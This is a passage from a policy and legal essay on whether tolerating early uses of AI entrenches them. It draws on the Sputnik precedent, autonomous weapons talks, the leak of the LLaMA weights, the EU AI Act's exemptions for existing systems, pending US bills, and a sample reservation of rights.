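Bode and Huelss defend part of this argument, that military practice can lower a standard without anyone making a legal claim. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof comes closer to defending all of it. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), she argued that armed forces already had weapons that could select and attack targets independently, and were using them with little criticism. She thought this undermined the claim that such weapons are inherently unlawful. It also made a ban less likely, in her view, because states would not want to give up weapons that were both lawful and effective. None of these writers bases the argument on Sputnik, so the comparison with it below is not theirs.

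Crootof's forecast has held up fairly well. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the draft before the experts in Geneva in 2025 still had a section on prohibitions and regulations. The mandate that governments agreed in November 2026 no longer mentioned prohibitions. But the talks run by consensus, so Russia and the United States could have obtained that result even if every other government had protested against autonomous weapons for years.

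Long use has not always prevented a ban, either. Most armies had used anti-personnel landmines for decades before a 1997 treaty banned them. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia, China and India did not, and five states on or near Russia's border have since decided to leave.

A state's power to block a ban therefore does not depend on whether anyone has tolerated its conduct. Tolerance may not add much to the conduct's legality either, since international law generally leaves states free to do what no rule forbids. A use of AI that no rule forbids is lawful from the first day, even if other governments object. Their silence matters mainly when existing law might already forbid the use, as the law of airspace might have forbidden Sputnik. It also matters when a prohibition could otherwise develop through custom, which can hardly happen while states openly engage in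 the conduct and nobody objects.

### Sputnik and AI compared

| Condition | Sputnik, 1957 | Early uses of AI | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Public announcement and open radio signals | Makers advertise automatic guns, but armies hide most details of targeting and hacking | Only for uses that governments disclose |
| A single kind of act | An object in orbit passes overhead | Shooting down missiles, suggesting targets, breaking into networks, making images | No. Each use needs its own practice |
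| Harmlessness | A radio transmitter that did nothing to people below | Anything from translation to an attack | Only for uses that nobody has much reason to protest against |
| Reciprocity | Both superpowers wanted to fly satellites | Military powers want similar tools, while many other states have none | Among the leading powers |
| A gap in the law | No agreed upper limit to airspace | Rules on force, intervention and the conduct of war already apply | Rarely, except on details such as the degree of human control |
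| Ability to object | Any government could send Moscow a note | The same for known acts by states, but many acts are secret or the work of companies | In part |

The most important difference is that orbiting is a single kind of act, while using AI can mean many. Freedom of overflight could spread from scientific satellites to spy satellites because the rule that emerged depended on where an object was, and both were in orbit. AI has no equivalent of orbit, since the same model can translate a menu or search a power station's software for flaws. A custom that permitted "the use of AI" would therefore settle almost nothing, and a government that relied on one would have to show that other states had accepted the particular use.

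The publication of model weights may be an exception. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Each release is a single, public act, companies have made many of them, and the files cross borders without any government's consent. Foreign governments could object but seldom do. In these respects, publishing weights resembles Sputnik more than any military use of AI does.

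Even here, the resemblance is limited. Companies publish most of the models, so only their governments' permission counts as state practice. More importantly, the receiving countries are in a stronger position than the countries under Sputnik were. India could not regulate a Soviet satellite, but it can criminalize running a particular model in India. If it says nothing when a Chinese or American company publishes a model, it keeps full authority over what people do with that model on its territory.

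Existing law also makes it harder to rely on silence in the case of AI. The ICJ advised in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to future weapons as well as existing ones. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether each new weapon would break international law. If an AI system attacks civilians, its operator cannot point to a gap in the law like the one that existed in 1957 for flight above the reach of aircraft. The operator's government would need a new exception to an established rule, and under the court's reasoning in the *Nicaragua* case, it would have to claim that exception openly. Governments that use AI in war have instead insisted that they follow the existing rules.

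States cannot change some rules by tolerating breaches of them. The International Law Commission lists the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rules of humanitarian law among the peremptory norms of international law, which ordinary treaties and customs cannot override.

But practice can change what an accepted rule means, and this is the most plausible way for tolerance of AI to have legal effects. Lawyers interpret a treaty partly by looking at later practice that shows what its parties agree it means. For example, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members for important decisions. Read literally, this would let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining. But the Council passed resolutions despite such abstentions for years, other UN members accepted this, and in 1971 the ICJ did too.

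The 1977 protocol requires armies to do everything "feasible" to verify that a target is military. If armies routinely approved a computer's recommendation after 20 seconds, and the other parties to the protocol knew this and accepted it, a court might one day conclude that 20 seconds is enough. No state would have to announce a new freedom for this to happen. But the court would need evidence that the parties agreed, and secrecy makes such evidence hard to get.

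### Free to change the law, unable to change the facts

An early use can become hard to reverse in two ways. Legal entrenchment means the law itself makes reversal hard, for instance because states have accepted a custom or a statute exempts existing products. Practical entrenchment means legislators can change the law, but people have come to depend on the use or nobody can undo it.

Within a single country, tolerating an activity does very little by itself to legally bind later lawmakers. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal there. Three years later, Kansas voters banned alcohol. The building had been worth $10,000 as a brewery and was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court upheld the ban and gave Mugler no compensation. Kansas had not promised to keep its laws unchanged when it let him build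 the brewery.

American courts have since required compensation for some regulations, mainly of land. The US Constitution also bars Congress from punishing people for acts that were legal when they committed them. A company that trains a powerful model today therefore cannot be prosecuted for doing so under a criminal law passed next year, but it has no right to train another.

Early uses of AI can become hard to reverse in practice, and published weights are the clearest example. In February 2023 the American company Meta released its LLaMA models to approved researchers only. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. The largest version had 65 billion weights of two bytes each, or 130 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in just under three hours. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the ones on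 people's own disks. Those copies last as long as somebody keeps them, unlike Sputnik, which fell out of orbit after three months.

Congress could ban possession of those weights tomorrow without violating customary law. Enforcement would be hard, though, and Congress could not control the copies in other countries.

One legislative response is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This is a sensible precaution for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. But a developer can't shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded, so for published models the important decision comes before release.

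Military uses can also become hard to give up in practice. If a navy has designed its ships' defences around guns that fire automatically, it can't go back to manual firing without exposing its crews to missiles that people are too slow to stop. Its government would resist a ban even if other states had protested from the start. A country that leads in a technology may also want to rely on practice before it accepts a treaty, as the US Air Force's lawyers advised in 1956. A government can take either position without believing that custom has made the use lawful.

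Investment has a similar effect. A company that has spent billions on a product will lobby to keep it legal, and its employees and customers will be on its side. This is probably a bigger obstacle to future rules on AI than any custom, but people can overestimate it. The bills before the US Congress became stricter during 2026 even as spending on AI grew enormously.

### How the European Union treats systems already in use

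The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, shows how legislators deal with early uses when they have full power to change the law. Article 5 bans some practices. The Act classifies other uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, as "high-risk" and allows them if providers meet requirements, including rules on data quality and human oversight.

Article 111 gives many existing systems lighter or later duties. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law) that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the aims include legal certainty and enough time for businesses to adapt. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The old and new wording appear side by side in EU AI Act's *Article 111*:

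| Existing system | Before the 2026 amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system on the market before a cut-off date | Exempt unless its design changes significantly. Cut-off: 2 August 2026 | Same exemption. Cut-off: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Part of a large EU database, such as those for visas and borders | Must comply by 31 December 2030 if on the market before 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
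| General-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Generator of synthetic text, images, audio or video on the market before 2 August 2026 | No extra time to start marking its output | Must mark its output by 2 December 2026 |
| Practice banned by Article 5 | No exemption | No exemption, and two more bans |

The legislators explained in 2026 that the exemption for high-risk systems covers a type and model of system, not just the individual copies already sold. A company that lawfully sells one copy before the cut-off may keep selling identical copies without additional obligations.

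Suppose that on 1 December 2027 a company delivers the first copy of a program that ranks job applicants. It can sell the same program to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches an equivalent program on 3 December has to meet all of them. By moving the cut-off, the legislators also extended this advantage to every system that reaches the market during the extra 16 or 24 months.

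The exemption may not last long, because it ends when the provider makes a significant change to the design, and software companies update their products often to keep up with competitors. This limit makes the rule more tolerable, but it also gives companies a reason to put off improvements.

Early use therefore brings a legal advantage in the EU, but only because legislators chose to grant it. They could repeal the exemption, and EU courts have long held that businesses cannot count on a law staying as it is.

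By contrast, Article 5's original bans, which took effect on 2 February 2025, cover systems that were on the market before that date as well as later ones, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a summary of the official guidelines by the law firm CMS. One ban prohibits software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who had bought such software in 2023 had to stop using it, but could keep using a program bought to rank job applicants.

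In 2026 the EU added two bans on practices that were already common. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited the marketing or professional use of AI to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to create child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council cited the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems as a reason for acting. The bans took effect less than five months after the law was adopted, with no exemption for existing systems. This is strong evidence that tolerating a practice does not bind a legislature, at least when the harm is obvious and the ban is narrow.

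The bans also show that practical entrenchment begins when a provider releases a model for download. A provider breaks the bans by marketing a system intended to make such images, or one that predictably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider that runs its system through a website can watch for misuse and correct it. When people get around the safeguards, the Act requires only reasonable corrective measures, and it takes into account how the provider distributed the system, "such as open-source releases". A business that uses a downloaded model to make the images is breaking the law. The Act does not restrict purely personal use, though criminal law may, and it cannot make the provider retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

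None of this applies to the uses for which international custom matters most, because Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text.

### Is it better to wait?

Rules made early may fit a technology badly. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. In 1907 they renewed it until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place, so the ban has never formally expired for the states that accepted it. Germany and France did not sign the renewal, and by 1915 German airships were bombing London.

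Early space law could have gone wrong in the same way. Tiros 1, the first successful weather satellite, orbited at about 700 kilometres. If governments had put John Cooper's 1957 limit of 966 kilometres into a treaty, the United States would have needed permission from dozens of countries to photograph clouds.

The EU's experience with AI also supports the case for waiting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the launch of ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. They later postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards were not ready, and conceded that the burden on businesses was "heavier than expected". A treaty with a hundred parties is much harder to amend than the EU's own law, which the EU could correct within two years.

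However, some early prohibitions have worked well. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army was known to have used them in battle. The United States, Russia and China all joined. The ban did not cover other military lasers and, like the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, required its parties to give up little.

Whether waiting is wise depends mostly on whether a late ban would still work, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a use of AI has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, governments need two years to find out whether it is, and a needless ban would do as much damage per year as a harmful use would.

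If governments ban the use first and lift the ban once they know it is harmless, people lose an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 years of benefits. If governments wait, and a ban ends the harm as soon as they discover it, the average is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 years of harm, so waiting is much better. But if nobody can recall the software and the harm lasts for 30 years, waiting leads to an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 years of harm, and banning first is better.

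These numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that governments repeal needless bans promptly, which the history of the balloon ban gives some reason to doubt. Still, the calculation suggests that early bans make the most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and less sense for a service that its provider can switch off.

The best-known appeal for early limits on AI comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began on 22 September 2025 during a session of the UN General Assembly. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), it asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. It wants them to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes", because many experts expect human control of AI to become harder in the coming years.

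The campaigners worry that AI uses will become entrenched in practice, leaving governments unable to intervene. This could happen even if every government had formally objected to every use. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the nearest thing to what the campaigners asked for is the decision in Geneva to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and that instrument may not be binding.

The campaign also wants red lines to build on existing legal frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. That is realistic, since companies will find it hard to object to limits they have already accepted, but it gives them considerable influence over where the limits start. In September 2026, a coalition of American advocacy groups, including ARI, objected to that kind of influence. Their letter to Senate leaders calls on the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards (ARI,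 2026).

### The bills before Congress

California Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argued for early action in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that inaction had left technology companies to regulate themselves and that "We failed on social media". Social media is a good example of practical entrenchment. Congress has always had the legal power to regulate social media companies, subject to the constitutional protection of free speech, but the companies now have billions of users and plenty of money for lobbying.

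By early December 2026 Congress had three substantial proposals on advanced AI before it but had enacted none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them.

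The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant of the three to entrenchment, because it would let the regulator require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities". Such a limit could take effect before a new ability existed, and so before anyone depended on it. However, most of the bill's measures would not apply until 18 months after it passed. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

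The three proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place, unlike some earlier drafts. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

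A federal law that blocks state rules would entrench early AI uses far more than silence from Congress does. California can still ban a risky product if Congress has done nothing about it, but not if Congress has passed a weak law that overrides the states. Anyone who wants a stricter rule then has to persuade Congress to return to a subject it thinks it has dealt with.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, raised a related objection to a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He argued that the bill could forestall stronger regulation later, and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. Weak laws do not always block stronger ones, since legislators often strengthen a modest first law after a scandal. But acting early is not enough to avoid entrenchment,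 because an early law can itself cause it.

### What a reservation of rights would have to say

By formally reserving their rights, governments could prevent one kind of legal entrenchment between them with little effort. No government appears to have done this for AI in general, though Türkiye and Panama made narrower statements about autonomous weapons.

A useful reservation would have to cover secret uses as well as known ones, and companies as well as armies. It should also preserve existing law, so that nobody could read it as an admission that a use is legal until governments ban it. And like the reservation in the Antarctic Treaty, it should have no end date. The following sentence is an invented example, which no government has used:

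> The Government of [State] declares that its silence about any use of artificial intelligence by another State, or by persons within that State's jurisdiction, is not acceptance that the use is lawful, whether or not the use is publicly known. This silence does not affect existing international law or the right of [State] to object to the use later or to support its prohibition.

A government could ask the UN Secretary-General to circulate this to all member states, so that none could later claim not to have seen it. Doing so would commit the government to very little, since the text does not call any particular use illegal.

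The clause's breadth is also a weakness. Courts give silence a meaning partly because states need to know their legal position. If every government used such a clause, nobody could rely on silence about AI, and a court might decide that a general statement from years earlier does not excuse a government from responding to a specific event. A government that learned of an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals, for example, would still need to send a specific protest. It could use the general reservation for the many cases where it lacked the facts.

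The government's conduct would have to match its words. America's own launches undercut the State Department's 1958 reservation about satellites. A state with automatic guns on its ships would have the same problem if it applied the example above to air defence. It would do better to explicitly accept that use and reserve its position on the rest.
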